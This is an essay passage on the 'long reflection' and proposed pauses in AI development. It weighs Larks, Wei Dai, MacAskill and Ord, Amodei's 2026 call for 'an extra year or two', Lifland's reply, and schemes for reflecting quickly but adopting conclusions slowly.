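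Larks, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, fears that the long reflection would be a great stagnation in which people became worse at thinking. War and commerce punish groups that misunderstand the world. Without those pressures, Larks expects ideas to spread because they are fun to believe or because believers punish doubters. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense and would use moral arguments to do so. Larks knows of no great advance that came from Japan's long isolation under the shoguns, and concludes that reflection should go on alongside economic growth and space settlement.

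Larks admits that the plan may not require an end to growth. The competitive pressures Larks values also have a poor moral record. Commerce rewarded planters who ran slave colonies efficiently, and it now rewards efficient factory farms. Still, competition exposes factual errors about how the world works, and many moral arguments depend on getting those facts right.

A ten-year reflection would largely spare the outside world from stagnation, but not the emulated philosophers, who would spend 10,000 subjective years in a sealed city without military or commercial pressure. Gloor has also pointed out that people often become committed altruists because some problem strikes them as desperately urgent, so those who reflect in a world with no urgent problems may form different values.

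### Wei Dai's pause

Dai doubts that people mainly lack time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he proposes instead that we hold off on powerful AI while humanity fixes its own flaws. He says people pursue power and status, which not everyone can have more of, and seldom admit how much this drives them. Everyday morality is partly a contest for status, in which careful philosophy often counts against a person. People also overrate their own judgement. If these flaws remain, another thousand years of thinking might only help people defend their own importance more elaborately.

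Dai prefers a pause of decades, combined with efforts to raise human intelligence. Each cohort of cleverer people could speed up the work once its members grew up. This plan is world-paced, since AIs can't shorten the roughly 25 years a child takes to grow up. Three successive cohorts would take about 75 years.

The plan is in some tension with Dai's view that the flaws on his list seem hard to fix even with more intelligence or help from AI. More intelligent people might just get better at competing for status. His main hope is that humanity's slow progress will continue if nobody gains the power to stop it. One commenter asked how we would know when humans were safe, suspected that the answer was never, and called the idea a non-starter.

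Ord also pictured the long reflection as coming before superintelligence. He would rather people developed narrower tools, such as theorem provers and Wikipedia. Nobody has to run the risks of building superintelligence, he says, so it makes sense to think first. Deep reflection reverses this order. To get the fast thinking, humanity has to build superintelligence, which is one of the largest gambles that Ord wanted to think about beforehand.

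### What a short pause buys

MacAskill also favours slowing down, but in an online exchange with Dai he argued that most of the benefit comes early. He was considering a period in which AIs rapidly improve AI software, and suggested that the value of extending it grows at most with the logarithm of its length. With logarithmic growth, every doubling is worth the same, so going from six months to a year helps as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He suspected that the returns diminish even faster, since people solve the easiest parts of most problems first and a little warning does a lot to prevent panic.

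Dai replied that the returns could rise for a while, because a good future may require people to solve several problems, and failure on any one would lose most of the value. He illustrated this by comparing the formula f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the length of the pause in years, f is the chance of solving one problem. It starts at 50%, and the chance of failure halves every decade. The fourth power is the chance of solving all four of four such problems, assuming that success on one doesn't affect the others.

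| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 2 years | 56% | 10% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the first decade helps twice as much as the second, but with four, the second helps slightly more. Dai gave two further reasons why a long pause might be worth disproportionately more. The cleverer cohorts would arrive only after decades. Humanity might also eventually understand its situation well enough to make a nearly ideal decision about AI, which would make the time just before that point extremely valuable.

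The disagreement matters a great deal for short pauses. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of total time, extending a six-month period by two years gives about 43% of the benefit of extending it by twenty. In Dai's example with four problems, a two-year pause gives only about 7% of the benefit of a twenty-year one. Both figures are illustrative, and Dai's depends heavily on the assumption that solving three of the four problems is nearly worthless. That may be true if one failure lets a dictator take over. It seems less true of population ethics, where a roughly right answer could still rule out the worst uses of the galaxies.

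### "An extra year or two"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI progress to slow, but not halt. Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that work on preventing the risks needs time to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment.

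Amodei wanted that time for making AI systems safe, so moral reflection would take time away from that work. AIs thinking a thousand times faster than people could do 2,000 subjective years of philosophy in two years. A citizens' assembly could also meet and report in that time, as British Columbia's did in less than a year. But the Irish argued about their abortion ban for 35 years before voting to remove it, and two years is too short to raise one of Dai's cohorts.

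Others working on AI risk consider the request much too small even for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he concludes that the two would probably have to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. Lifland was responding to Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

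Governments resisted even the modest version. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the slowdown. But Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected it and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* attacked it as an attempt to hold China back. If governments resist an extra year or two, they are unlikely to agree to centuries, so reflection that depends on a long halt has poor prospects for now.

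### Fast exploration and slow adoption

Different parts of a reflection can run at different speeds. AIs could spend two years searching for arguments about how to use the galaxies and publish everything they find, including the objections they couldn't answer. People could then take 50 years to audit the work, argue about it and raise a generation that knows it well. Nobody would have to adopt a conclusion as quickly as the AIs reached it. During the extra 50 years, about one galaxy in 100 million would move out of reach.

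Some conclusions deserve a quicker response because acting on them is easy to reverse. If the AIs found a serious reason to think that a certain kind of digital mind suffers, a government could ban its creation within weeks and lift the ban later if the argument failed. Permission is harder to reverse. If a government allowed companies to create ten billion such minds during a 20-year trial, it could forbid new ones afterward, but the ten billion would already exist and might have a right to go on living.

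People could also settle only the questions that can't wait. They may have to decide soon what goals to give powerful AIs and who may control them, but they don't have to choose a theory of population ethics this century. An early answer could expire on a set date unless people renew it. This would work only if whoever gained from the answer couldn't prevent it from expiring.

People can still take useful action in the meantime. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposed "inching forward a bit, seeing what happens", starting with changes that hardly anyone considers wrong, such as ending poverty. This would give the reflection some of the contact with reality that Larks wants. It would also teach people about unfamiliar conditions before they face much stranger ones. However, a long series of small steps can still lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen.

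Some space travel could begin before the reflection ends. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If a ship left for it at 99% of the speed of light, people on Earth could reflect for another 25,000 years and still send instructions that would arrive before it. At half the speed of light, they would have 2.5 million years. Waiting would lose so little that the better reason to leave early would be safety, since scattered settlements are harder to wipe out than one planet. But the ship would have to be built to follow instructions sent thousands of years after it left, and anyone who seized the transmitter could control it too.
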